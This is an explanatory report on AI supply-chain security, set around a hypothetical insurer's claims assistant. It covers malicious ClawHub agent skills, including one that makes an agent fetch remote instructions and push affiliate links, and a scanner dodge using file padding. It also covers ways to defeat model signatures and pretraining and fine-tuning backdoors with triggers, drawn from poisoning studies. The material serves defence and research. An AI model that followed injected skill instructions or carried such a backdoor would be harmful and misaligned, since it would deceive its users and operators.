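The security company Koi audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, or 12%, as The Hacker News (2026) reported in February. Of these, 335 supposedly required another piece of software, which was actually a program that steals passwords from Macs.

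Publishing a skill on ClawHub took only one text file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated their own download counts and ratings, much as the people behind the fake OpenAI model had done. By 5 February investigators had linked at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677 of them.

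Other counts vary enormously:

- Koi later raised its total to 824 as the marketplace grew, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026).
- *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 by hand in an older copy of ClawHub. This is a minimum because the researchers did not have time to check every skill their scanner flagged.
- *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a study that collected 98,380 skills from several public registries and confirmed 157 as malicious from their behaviour, or 0.16%.

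The gap between 12% and 0.16% exists partly because Koi examined one marketplace during an attack, while the larger study covered several and required stronger proof. A few attackers can also raise the share by uploading hundreds of near-identical skills. I would not treat either number as the chance that a given skill is malicious.

ClawHub added automatic scanning after the February reports. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the marketplace from February to May 2026 and still found five malicious skills available for download. One had a file with 22 megabytes of padding, because many scanners skip very large files. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such skills and would benefit from showing that free scanning isn't enough, but ClawHub's operators accepted the findings and deleted all five.

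Two of the five used no ordinary malware. One posed as a financial adviser and told the agent to fetch a product list from an outside website, then recommend the products through links that presumably earned the skill's publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list after installation. Pinning the skill would have frozen its instructions but not the list, so a reviewer needs to check which outside addresses a skill contacts as well as what its files contain.

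The insurer has little reason to let its claims assistant install skills. If handlers want a new function, an engineer can read the skill line by line, remove anything that fetches further instructions, and add a fixed copy.

### How far a bad component can spread

Few organisations could read all the code they depend on. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) studied 48 open-source projects that together cover the main jobs in an AI system, from collecting data to serving a model. They used a language model to suggest candidates and kept those with documented use in real products.

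The 48 projects list 4,664 direct dependencies. Following the dependencies of those dependencies gives 11,508 packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the packages add another 309 million, for a total of about 392 million. An organisation that chooses these projects therefore also takes in nearly four times as much code that it did not choose.

A single organisation would rarely run all 48, and the insurer would probably need far fewer. But the count leaves out some indirect dependencies of projects written in C and C++. The figures therefore give only a rough indication of scale.

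Cesarano and Monperrus also argue that AI systems need something like a lock file for the whole system. An ordinary lock file covers software packages, but it doesn't record that an adapter works only with one exact base model, or that a retrieval index works only with the encoder that built it. If an engineer at the insurer updates the encoder and forgets to rebuild the index, the assistant will keep running but retrieve less relevant pages. The insurer can reduce this risk by keeping a list of the hashes of the base weights, adapter, tokeniser, encoder, index and system prompt that it tested together.

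Models also spread through other people's work. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched for uses of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged by January 2026.

| Where the flagged models appeared | Number found |
|---|---|
| Public code repositories on GitHub | 5,040 |
| Software packages, mostly container images | 185 |
| Models fine-tuned from a flagged model | 419 |
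| Public demonstration apps on Hugging Face | 1,239 |

Of the flagged models, 3,757 (22.1%) appeared in at least one GitHub repository. One sentiment classifier appeared in 449 repositories and 82 apps, and other people had fine-tuned 24 models from it. Only four of those 24 had moved to the safetensors format.

These numbers do not show that malware has spread this far. Nguyen and colleagues call the models "vulnerable", but scanner flags are often false alarms. The most-referenced model on their list is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing. The model with the most fine-tuned versions is from the YOLO family, which often sets off scanners. Of the 419 fine-tuned models, the database had flagged only 43, although it had not scanned many of the rest.

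The study does show how widely a malicious model could spread before anyone removed it. Deleting the original from the hub would not remove copies in container images or models that others had built from it. Whether those derived models were dangerous would depend on the attack, since saving the weights in a new format removes malicious code but not a backdoor.

The researchers also analysed 1,156 Python files that used flagged models and found no recurring code pattern for checking where a model came from. Their method looks for common patterns, so it could miss a few careful developers. Even so, it seems most people who load these models trust the default settings, and some turn the protections off.

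### Ordinary packages and tampered weights

In the Help Net Security interview, Lee says most supply-chain incidents still hit ordinary software packages and developers' everyday work, while tampered weights and poisoned document stores remain mostly research demonstrations. He gives no figures. He recommends spending on network segmentation, which his company sells, before AI security tools. Segmentation divides a network so that an attacker who takes over one machine can't reach the others.

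The LiteLLM attack fits Lee's claim well. The fake OpenAI model fits it less neatly because the attackers used a model hub, but the harm came from an ordinary password-stealing program. ClawHub is the hardest case for the claim because attackers used a marketplace that exists only for AI agents, and did so on a large scale. Yet *MalSkillBench* (2026) classified 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, found that 607 (86.3%) relied on a fake software requirement, and concluded that most of the sample was familiar supply-chain abuse in a new setting. None of the three cases depended on altered weights.

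Lee is probably right about the incidents people have found, but he may be wrong about how often tampering happens, because some attacks are much easier to find than others. The LiteLLM malware crashed computers, and people tend to discover password theft when someone uses the stolen passwords. A backdoor in a model's weights gives no such sign until its trigger appears, and malware scanners miss it. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that tampered weights are rare.

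His advice on segmentation is reasonably sound, despite his commercial interest. The LiteLLM malware had to send the stolen credentials to an outside address, so limiting the server to a short list of approved addresses would have blocked the transfer. But a lock file would have kept the malware off the server, and it costs almost nothing. Segmentation would also do little to stop a malicious skill that told the claims assistant to misuse its own mail tool, because the assistant is meant to send mail.

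## Proving who made a model and whether it was changed

A lock file keeps unexpected files off the insurer's server, but it doesn't show who made the files it lets in. For that, publishers and buyers use signatures, attestations and AI bills of materials, all of which depend on hashes. Each of these supports a narrower conclusion than that a model is "authentic", though people often speak as if any one of them proved it.

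### Hashes, signatures, attestations and AIBOMs

A hash is a string computed from a file using a public formula. The usual formula, SHA-256, produces 64 characters whatever the file's size. Changing a single weight in a model gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Anybody can compute a hash, so it doesn't show where the file came from.

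To sign a file, a publisher keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. A program makes the signature from the private key and the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can check it. Nobody can make a signature that passes this check without the private key.

An attestation is a signed statement about how a file was produced. In-toto, an open-source framework for attestations, records the hashes of each step's input and output files. An attestation for the insurer's adapter might state that a particular server produced it by running a certain training script on certain base weights and 40,000 letters. Because the attestation contains the adapter's hash, nobody can pass it off as describing another adapter.

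An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) usually gives a version and a hash for each component it lists, but anyone can write or edit the file. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) warn in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* that an attacker can forge an unsigned AIBOM or add a malicious component to it without anyone noticing.

| Record | What it establishes | Who can rely on it | What it leaves open |
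|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to one that somebody hashed earlier | Anyone who got the hash from a source they trust | Who made the file |
| Signature | Someone with a certain key vouched for the file | Anyone who knows whose key it is | How the signer made the file, and whether the key was in the right hands |
| Attestation | The signer made certain claims about how this exact file came about | Anyone who trusts the signer to have observed the work | Whether the claims are true |
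| AIBOM | Somebody listed these components | Staff who need to know what to check, provided they trust whoever signed the list | Whether the list is complete and correct |

### Signing a model in four files

Suppose the publisher of letters-8b releases it as a configuration file, a tokeniser and two files of weights. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine the tokeniser from one release with the weights from another, and every signature would still be valid. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a specification for signing models of any format or size, covers the whole set with one signature. With Sigstore, a public signing service, the publisher's side works like this:

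1. A program computes the hash of each file.
2. The program writes a manifest, a list that gives each file's path and hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes.
3. The publisher's training system logs in to Sigstore and receives a certificate tied to that login. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate is valid only for long enough to sign one model.
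4. The program signs the manifest.
5. Sigstore adds the signature and certificate to a public log whose existing entries nobody can change.
6. The publisher puts the manifest, signature and certificate in a small extra file beside the model.

A publisher that prefers to manage its own keys can sign with an ordinary key pair, and OpenSSF keeps the hashing method and signature format the same.

The insurer's software checks the model. According to *model-signing 1.1.1*, the documentation for OpenSSF's signing tool, the tool first verifies the signature, then recomputes the hash of every file and compares the results with the signed hashes.

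If an intruder changes a few numbers in the second weights file, the signature check still passes because the manifest has not changed. The hash comparison passes for the other three files and fails for the altered one, so the engineers know which file to replace.

| What the intruder does | Signature on the manifest | File hashes | Signer's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alters one weights file | Valid | One mismatch | As expected |
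| Alters the file and corrects its hash in the manifest | Invalid | All match | Unproven |
| Does both, then signs the new manifest from another account | Valid | All match | Wrong |
| Substitutes an older release that the publisher did sign | Valid | All match | As expected |
| Deletes the signature | Missing | Nothing to compare | Unknown |

The third attack succeeds if the insurer accepts any valid signature, so its engineers have to tell the software whose signature to expect. The fourth passes every check, which matters if the older release has a known weakness. The insurer still needs the pinned hash of the version it approved to catch this attack. The fifth works against any organisation that accepts unsigned models.

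The insurer should repeat the check whenever a server loads the model. An encrypted connection protects a model only during the download, as Sharif points out in an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. Such a connection would not stop an intruder from altering the file on the insurer's own disk a month later.

These tools are fairly new. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable release in April 2025, with project leaders from Google, the chip maker NVIDIA and HiddenLayer. The specification followed in June, and the software had reached version 1.1.1 by May 2026. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, though this covers only one publisher's models on one site.

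### "The signature is valid, so the model is safe"

This argument is tempting because a valid signature is often the only hard evidence a buyer has. Written out in full, it needs five premises:

1. The signature matches the files on the server.
2. The publisher made the signature, and not somebody using its key or account.
3. Nobody tampered with the model or its training data before the publisher signed.
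4. The publisher is honest.
5. A model from an honest publisher, free of tampering, is safe for the work the insurer gives it.

Google (2025) accurately describes the purpose of signing as letting users verify that the model they run is exactly the one its developers created. Checking the signature does not show whether that model is good.

The second premise fails when someone steals a key. Sigstore reduces this risk because its certificates expire quickly, so there is no long-lived key to steal. But a thief who takes over the publisher's account or training system can request a new, valid certificate. Sigstore's log only makes the false signature visible. The company still has to watch for entries it did not make, and the insurer may install the model before anyone notices one. Sigstore therefore overstates the protection when it says the log prevents a rogue insider from releasing a model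 as if the company had signed it.

The third premise fails when poisoning happens before signing. If a contractor alters the claims letters before fine-tuning, the insurer's engineers will train a bad adapter and sign it in good faith. The signature then protects the bad adapter from changes. Red Hat lists model and dataset poisoning among the attacks that such measures help to prevent, but this is true only of changes made after the model or data has been signed.

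Testing does not fill this gap. *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain*, from Semgrep, which sells code-security tools, says there is currently no reliable way to detect a planted backdoor, particularly one aimed at a specific user. It also says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model, though such an attack could easily go unnoticed.

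The fourth premise fails when the publisher is dishonest, even if no security is breached. Whoever uploaded the fake OpenAI model could have signed it from their own account, and the signature would have been valid. It would have protected only users who knew which account OpenAI really uses.

The fifth premise would be doubtful even if the others were true, because an honestly made model can still follow instructions hidden in a customer's email or output a made-up payout limit.

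Signing is still worth the small effort it takes. Many intruders can reach the files but not the signing account, and signing stops them from passing off an altered model as the publisher's. It also lets the insurer assess the publisher instead of the model's billions of numbers. The insurer can investigate a publisher, sign a contract with it and complain to it afterwards.

### Why retraining cannot settle the matter

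Some ordinary software projects have reproducible builds, meaning that anyone who compiles the published source code in the same way gets exactly the same program. Anyone can therefore rebuild the program and compare its hash with that of the publisher's version. If the hashes match, the publisher added nothing that isn't in the source.

The same approach usually fails for models. Training normally starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. An engineer can repeat both by fixing the seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices, but the arithmetic can still differ. Graphics chips add many numbers at once, and the order of the additions can vary from run to run, which can change the total because computers round each result. On a machine that kept only three digits, 100 + 0.4 would round to 100, and adding another 0.4 would leave it at 100. Adding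 0.4 + 0.4 first would give 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 would round to 101.

Each step of training builds on the weights from the step before, so tiny differences can grow. Even without tampering, two runs of the same procedure can produce different weights and therefore different hashes, so a mismatch is not evidence of fraud. Engineers can sometimes get identical results by using the same chips and software and forcing a fixed order of operations, which tends to slow training. However, outsiders rarely have the publisher's exact equipment, let alone its data or budget.

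Radanliev and colleagues report 98.7% "reproducibility fidelity" for their AIBOM system, based on whether repeating an analysis in a second, matching software environment gave the same files byte for byte. Their main test case was a cancer-prediction model built with XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, so the figure is not evidence that retraining a large language model would reproduce the same model.

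Comparing behaviour instead of weights would help a little. If the retrained model answered a thousand test questions much like the original, the publisher's account would be more plausible, but the test would probably miss a backdoor that needs a rare trigger. Even a perfect match of the weights would not prove the third premise, because retraining on the same poisoned data would produce the same poisoned model.

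### Recording the training as it happens

If nobody can repeat the training, someone trustworthy can observe it instead. Software developers have a framework for this, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which sets graded requirements for build systems and the records they keep. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) argues that SLSA and Sigstore rely on reproducible builds and signatures and largely overlook where training data came from and how a model changes over time.

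Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues built a training platform that acts as the observer (*AIBoMGen*, 2026). A developer uploads a dataset, a model and some settings, but cannot run code on the platform. The platform trains the model in a container, an isolated software environment, and hashes all inputs and outputs. It then writes an in-toto record and an AIBOM and signs both with its own key. Anyone with the public key can later check the AIBOM, the in-toto record or a single file, or have the platform rehash everything in its storage.

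The developer therefore has no opportunity to lie about which dataset file the platform used. This is an improvement on a model card, a description that publishers write themselves and post with a model, and that nobody has to verify.

Producing the AIBOM took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, whether training lasted 13 seconds or 231. The researchers ran these tests on one computer with a consumer graphics card. They lengthened training with more passes over the data, which does not increase the amount to hash. A large language model has far more bytes to hash, but hashing them would still take very little time compared with training the model.

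The evidence on security is thinner. The paper's summary says that AIBoMGen "reliably detects unauthorized modifications", but its threat evaluation argues through classes of attack and gives no count of attacks tried. It leaves several openings:

- The platform checks that a dataset has the right structure, not that its contents are honest, so poisoned data passes.
- A single key signs everything, and a thief who had it could forge any record.
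- An attacker who broke out of the container could interfere with the training or the records.
- The record covers training only, so it does not show which model the insurer later put into service.

The insurer could not use AIBoMGen for its adapter, because the platform handles only classification and regression (sorting items into categories and predicting numbers) and supports only one library, TensorFlow. Its designers chose this limit because a user who could run any code might falsify the record. They also describe alternatives that rely on special hardware. One of these, AICert, uses a security chip to tie together the training settings, data hashes and resulting weights, and it supports fine-tuning in a fixed container. AICert is closer to what the insurer needs, although it records little of what happens during training.

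Any such platform requires the buyer to trust its operator instead of the publisher. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer-protection agency might back one. If the insurer ran its own platform, the records would help it catch a dishonest contractor but would be weaker evidence to a regulator who doubted the insurer.

### A gate that demands evidence

Records are useful only if an organisation refuses models that lack them. Tan and colleagues propose a "promotion gate", software that checks each model before it enters a training or production system and then allows, quarantines or blocks it.

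The gate checks for two sets of claims. Training claims cover the data, code, software environment, settings, hardware and logs used or produced in training the model. Release claims cover the model's identity and hash, its file format, any accompanying code, the results of scans and basic tests, and the permissions it requires. The publisher would issue the training claims as in-toto statements signed through Sigstore, and the release claims as an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) with supporting evidence.

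In the worked example, a team downloads a model that names no signer and comes in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing, such as a signature or a copy in a safer format. If the organisation also loads the model in an isolated test environment and sees it try to contact an outside address, the gate blocks it.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* is a four-page position paper with a planned evaluation but no results. Tan and colleagues intend to test the gate on a compromised software package, malicious files from Hugging Face and models with backdoors. They would measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one of the gate's rules. A gate that quarantined every model would score 100%, so the number of harmless models stopped, which they also plan to count, will matter just as much.

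They also plan to count how often staff make exceptions to the rules, which may be the most important number. As long as few publishers supply signed claims, a strict gate will quarantine most of what engineers want to use. At the insurer, people with deadlines would soon learn how to get an exception, and the gate would become a formality. It would be more workable to start by requiring signatures for the insurer's own adapters, where it controls both signing and verification, and a documented manual review for everything else.

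### AIBOM formats and their limits

There are two competing formats for AIBOMs, CycloneDX from OWASP and SPDX from the Linux Foundation. Both began as ways to list software and later added fields for models and datasets. In research papers from 2026, Tan and colleagues chose CycloneDX 1.6, Radanliev and colleagues extended CycloneDX 1.5, and Vandendriessche and colleagues cited version 3.0.1 of SPDX's AI fields.

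Vandendriessche and colleagues say adoption is limited, and they blame a shortage of mature tools, the work of keeping the lists up to date and rival formats. They cite a survey in which only about half the respondents were familiar even with the ordinary software version.

Radanliev and colleagues also note that programs for generating software inventories often produce different lists from the same input. If a supplier's AIBOM and the insurer's own scan disagree, the cause may be an undeclared component or just a difference between the programs. The insurer would do well to use one generator throughout and compare its results over time.

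Where an AIBOM's information comes from matters more than its format. The tool ALOHA builds AIBOMs for models on Hugging Face from the details posted there. This saves work, but if a publisher falsely states that it trained a model from scratch, the same claim will appear in the AIBOM in a more official-looking form. Sharif similarly criticises CycloneDX and SPDX for recording a model's ancestry without verifying it. AIBoMGen shows that a CycloneDX file can be signed, but its entries can still be false because a signature only identifies who vouched for the file.

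### Most models come without proof

Most model repositories "provide no cryptographic assurance of who trained a model", according to *The State of AI Security* (2026), an annual report from the networking company Cisco. The same passage, quoted in IT Brew's *AI risks are getting more sophisticated*, says they also give no such assurance about the data behind a model, later changes to it or its country of origin. Cisco appears to use "repositories" to mean hubs such as Hugging Face, not the folders of individual models.

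The quoted sentence gives no count, so it is better read as an informed judgement than as a measurement. It is surely right about who trained a model and on what data, since anyone with a hub account can post any description. It is too sweeping about later changes, because a pinned commit hash on Hugging Face would reveal any made after the first download. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) makes the milder claim that many repositories provide limited assurance, which fits the facts better.

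Even a careful buyer will therefore meet models with no useful records. Some are merged, which means somebody combined the weights of several models, for example by averaging them. Others are distilled from a model that the publisher doesn't name. Cisco gives the example of the coding company Cursor, whose Composer 2 model was partly built on Kimi 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

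### Testing a model's ancestry

Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, a free program released in April 2026, estimates whether two models share a common origin. It begins by comparing their configurations. If these leave the matter unclear, it takes five measurements from the weights:

- how the embeddings of different word fragments are arranged relative to one another
- how large those embeddings are
- the values in the small normalisation layers, which fine-tuning barely changes
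- how the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer
- how closely the individual weights match

The last of these is the easiest to follow. The program takes a sample of weights from matching layers in the two models, treats each sample as a long list of numbers, a and b, and computes their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a|, the length of a, is the square root of a · a. Two models trained separately score close to 0, even if they have the same design, because their weights started from unrelated random numbers. Fine-tuning changes the weights only a little. If the change is one tenth as long as a and in an unrelated direction, the similarity is 1/√1.01, or about 0.995. A fine-tuned copy can therefore remain recognisable even with a new name and writing style.

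The program combines the measurements into a score from 0 to 1 and treats 0.70 or more as a sign of shared origin. It leaves the tokeniser out of the score because unrelated models often use the same one.

Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, and the kit misclassified four (3.6%). It recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or compressed copy, including those released by a different organisation under another name. Cisco does not divide the four errors into misses and false alarms, but it says they all involved extreme changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model down to four layers or completely rebuilding the vocabulary. A model changed in these ways is still a descendant of the original, so all four errors were presumably misses. That would mean the kit missed 4 of the 55 related pairs (about 7%) and raised no false alarms among the 56 unrelated pairs.

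No false alarms in 56 pairs is a good result, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%. Even a 1% rate would produce one or two false matches in an average scan, because the kit's scan mode compares one model with a library of about 150 known ones. Cisco does not say whether it set the kit's scoring on the same 111 pairs. If it did, the results would look better than they would on new models.

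Cisco says the kit's first stage can confidently classify two models as related if their architecture specifications are identical, but also that a configuration file can't show whether somebody copied the weights. It is safer to rely on the second statement, since anyone can copy a configuration file. The insurer should insist on the weight comparison whenever the answer matters.

The kit's performance on merged models is harder to judge from these results. Cisco's list of difficult cases includes adapters merged into their base model, but not models that combine several parents. If the parents were fine-tuned from the same base, as is common, the kit would probably identify that base, since all the parents resemble it. Identifying which fine-tuned versions were merged would be harder, and one of those could be the source of a backdoor.

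Distillation can defeat weight comparison altogether, because a student model that starts from random weights and learns only from another model's answers inherits none of the teacher's weights. In that case, or when the insurer can reach a model only through a supplier's online service, the only option is to compare outputs by giving both models the same unusual questions and looking for shared mistakes or turns of phrase. Similar answers are weaker evidence than similar weights, because models trained on the same public text can give similar answers even if neither learned from the other. Cisco's error rates do not apply to output comparisons.

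A publisher could also deliberately disguise a copy. Cisco's difficult cases involved changes that developers make for ordinary reasons, and Cisco reports no test against someone trying to fool the kit.

### What counts as descent

A test of a model's ancestry needs a definition of descent. Cisco's Model Provenance Constitution defines one model as descended from another if a chain of copying, further training, merging, compression or distillation connects their weights. Sharing a design, a tokeniser or training data is not enough. Two sizes of the same model, such as Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, count as independent if the publisher trained each from scratch, and so do two separate training runs from the same seed.

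Cisco's definition is sensible for licences, where the question is whether somebody reused another company's work, but it is less suitable for security. Two models trained separately on the same poisoned data could both contain the same backdoor and still count as independent under this definition.

The same difficulty affects doubtful cases, which Cisco labels as independent by default. Cisco reasons that a false match could lead to a false accusation, while other safeguards would catch a missed match. For the insurer, a missed match may be the worse mistake, because it could leave a model with a known weakness in service. Its security team should therefore investigate a score just under 0.70, even if its lawyers would not.

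A publisher's name or nationality is weak evidence of who made a model or whether it was changed. Cisco's August 2026 study *Models Don't Have Passports* found that a model's link to an earlier model can remain statistically detectable after the name on the model card changes. It also cites earlier research in which backdoors and biases survived further training and re-release. Reporting on the study in *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?*, Townsend (2026) notes that a country-of-origin label can hide a model's dependencies from buyers. A company that bans models from one country may still be running a model derived from one of them under a local publisher's name.

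Fine-tuning someone else's open-weight model is normal and often permitted, so the insurer would not have proof of an attack if letters-8b matched a model that its publisher had never mentioned. The insurer should ask the publisher to explain, read the parent model's licence, and add the parent to its own AIBOM so that the team responsible for the claims assistant hears about any flaw reported in the parent.

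## Data poisoning and backdoors

A model trained on poisoned data learns the bad behaviour from the examples, so the attacker does not have to break a signature or hide code in a file.

### How poisoned examples change the weights

During training, a program gives the model a batch of examples and has it predict each next token, which is a word or part of a word. For each example the program computes a loss, L, which is high when the model gave the correct token a low probability. It then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss:

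w_new = w_old − η · (1/B) · Σ ∇L_i(w_old)

The weights are w, B is the number of examples in the batch, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The gradient ∇L_i is the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss on example i fastest, so subtracting it lowers the loss. The program treats a poisoned example like any other. If 20 of the insurer's letters approve payment whenever a certain repair firm is named, each of them moves the weights towards approving payment when that name appears.

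Clean examples can reverse the effect of poisoned ones, but mainly when they concern the same situation. If the poisoned examples target one repair firm's name, thousands of clean letters about other repair firms do little to change how the model responds to that name. This is probably why clean data weakens the effect of poisoning less than one might expect.

Poisoning can make a model worse at everything. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) examined this by mixing gibberish, or text that switches language, into the training data of models of four sizes, then testing them on clean text. The damage from a given share of poison depended on the model's size and on how far training had progressed. An insurer using a model poisoned this way would probably notice, because every draft would get worse.

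A targeted error affects one subject and needs no trigger. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), researchers added text favouring one of two rival names to public discussions in the training data. When 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned, a model with 65 million parameters preferred that name 73.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% for a clean model. When 0.001% were poisoned, the shift was only 3 percentage points.

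A backdoor is harder to find than either of these, because ordinary use may never supply the trigger.

### Web pages, letters, ratings and altered models

Anyone can publish a web page that might end up in a model's pretraining data, the large body of text on which a publisher first trains it. An attacker cannot choose which pages the publisher collects, but can improve the odds by targeting popular sources. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Those tokens would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset.

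Poisoning web data can be cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) gives a cost of about $60 to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its some 400 million captioned images. The dataset lists web addresses instead of storing the pictures, so an attacker can buy an expired address and put a different picture there before anyone downloads it.

An organisation's fine-tuning data is much smaller than training data collected from the web, and fewer people can reach it, but those people have far more influence over it. For example, a contractor who prepares an insurer's letters for fine-tuning can be sure that an altered letter will enter the training set unless somebody checks. Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors often supply such data and that researchers have studied this route less than poisoning through the web.

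Attackers can also poison a model through user feedback. Many publishers ask people to rate a model's answers, train a second model to predict the ratings, and then train the first to earn high predicted ratings. A dishonest rater can give high marks to bad answers whenever a trigger appears. Souly and colleagues cite attacks of this kind, including one by Rando and Tramèr in 2023. The insurer would face this risk if it trained the assistant on its handlers' ratings. Because handlers log in, the insurer could trace suspicious ratings to one person, which would be harder with anonymous customer ratings.

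An attacker has the most control when publishing a modified open-weight model, because nothing has to get past another organisation's data checks. The attacker can train the backdoor, test it and confirm that the model still does well on standard benchmarks before uploading it. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

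### The 250-document study

In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest study of pretraining poisoning up to that point. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. For this study, Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to poison a model, regardless of the amount of clean data.

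The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power, so the smallest was trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount, which extended the range down to 6 billion tokens.

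For each of these eight combinations of model and dataset, the researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They repeated each of the 24 set-ups three times with different random seeds, producing 72 models.

Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a made-up trigger word, then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Anthropic says the team chose gibberish because they could measure it as soon as pretraining ended. Many other backdoors, such as writing insecure code, can only be measured reliably after further training for the task.

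The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when a text consists of tokens that the model considered unlikely:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln p_i)

N is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability the model gave to token i. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then visibly damaged.

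With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. It failed with 100, so the smallest number that works for this backdoor is between 100 and 250.

The timing of the backdoor's appearance also suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters most. In Anthropic's charts, the runs with 250 poisoned documents show the backdoor appearing between about 45% and 75% of the way through training, when the models had trained on roughly 110 to 190 of them. In the runs with 500, it started to appear about a quarter of the way through, after about 125 poisoned documents.

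The often-quoted share of poisoned data in the largest model comes from this calculation:

1. The poisoned documents had an average of 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens.
2. The largest model trained on 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens.
3. 420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 = 0.0000016, or about 0.00016%.

The same 420,000 tokens made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's data. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's data, a share used in earlier experiments, would have taken about 155,000 documents of this length.

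The team tried a second backdoor on Pythia, a family of open models with published copies saved throughout training. They continued training the 6.9-billion-parameter version on data that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, even though their share ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Packing many poisoned examples into one batch made the attack less efficient, possibly because the model then took fewer training steps on them.

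### Fine-tuning and further clean training

Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

They found the same when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, through OpenAI's public service. A backdoor that switched the model's answers to German succeeded more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate mattered much more than the size of the dataset. In the smallest dataset, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

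The researchers fitted an equation to the Llama results, where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples:

success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

According to this equation, an attacker needs about 17 poisoned examples for a 50% success rate in a dataset of 1,000, and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. For 40,000 letters, the attacker also needs about 20, or one letter in 2,000.

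This is a rough guide. The researchers warn that small changes to the data or method could give a different equation. Their equation for GPT-3.5-turbo, which has a constant rounded to one digit, gives about 32 to 37 examples for an 80% success rate, but the actual runs needed 50 to 90.

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors, but by very different amounts:

| Model | Where the poison was | Further training | Effect on the backdoor |
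|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | Pretraining | At least 1,700 steps on ordinary text | Weakened slowly |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Start of fine-tuning | Up to 100,000 harmless examples | Success rate fell almost to zero |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Fine-tuning | 100 corrective examples | Success rate fell below 30% |
| Pythia 6.9B | Pretraining | 2,000 corrective examples | Success rate fell almost to zero |

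The corrective examples paired German questions with English answers, which teaches the opposite of the planted behaviour. The last two rows are therefore encouraging only for a defender who already suspects what the backdoor does. An insurer that did not know which repair firm an attacker had chosen could not easily write such examples.

### Later evidence

Several studies from 2026 add to these results, but none repeats the backdoor experiment on a larger model. In July, Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep, made an open-weight model write vulnerable code by fine-tuning it on ten poisoned examples. This took about an hour and cost under $100, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. Larger models were easier to poison than smaller ones. Her result fits the finding that a few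 examples can be enough, but it comes from one person's experiment and covers only fine-tuning.

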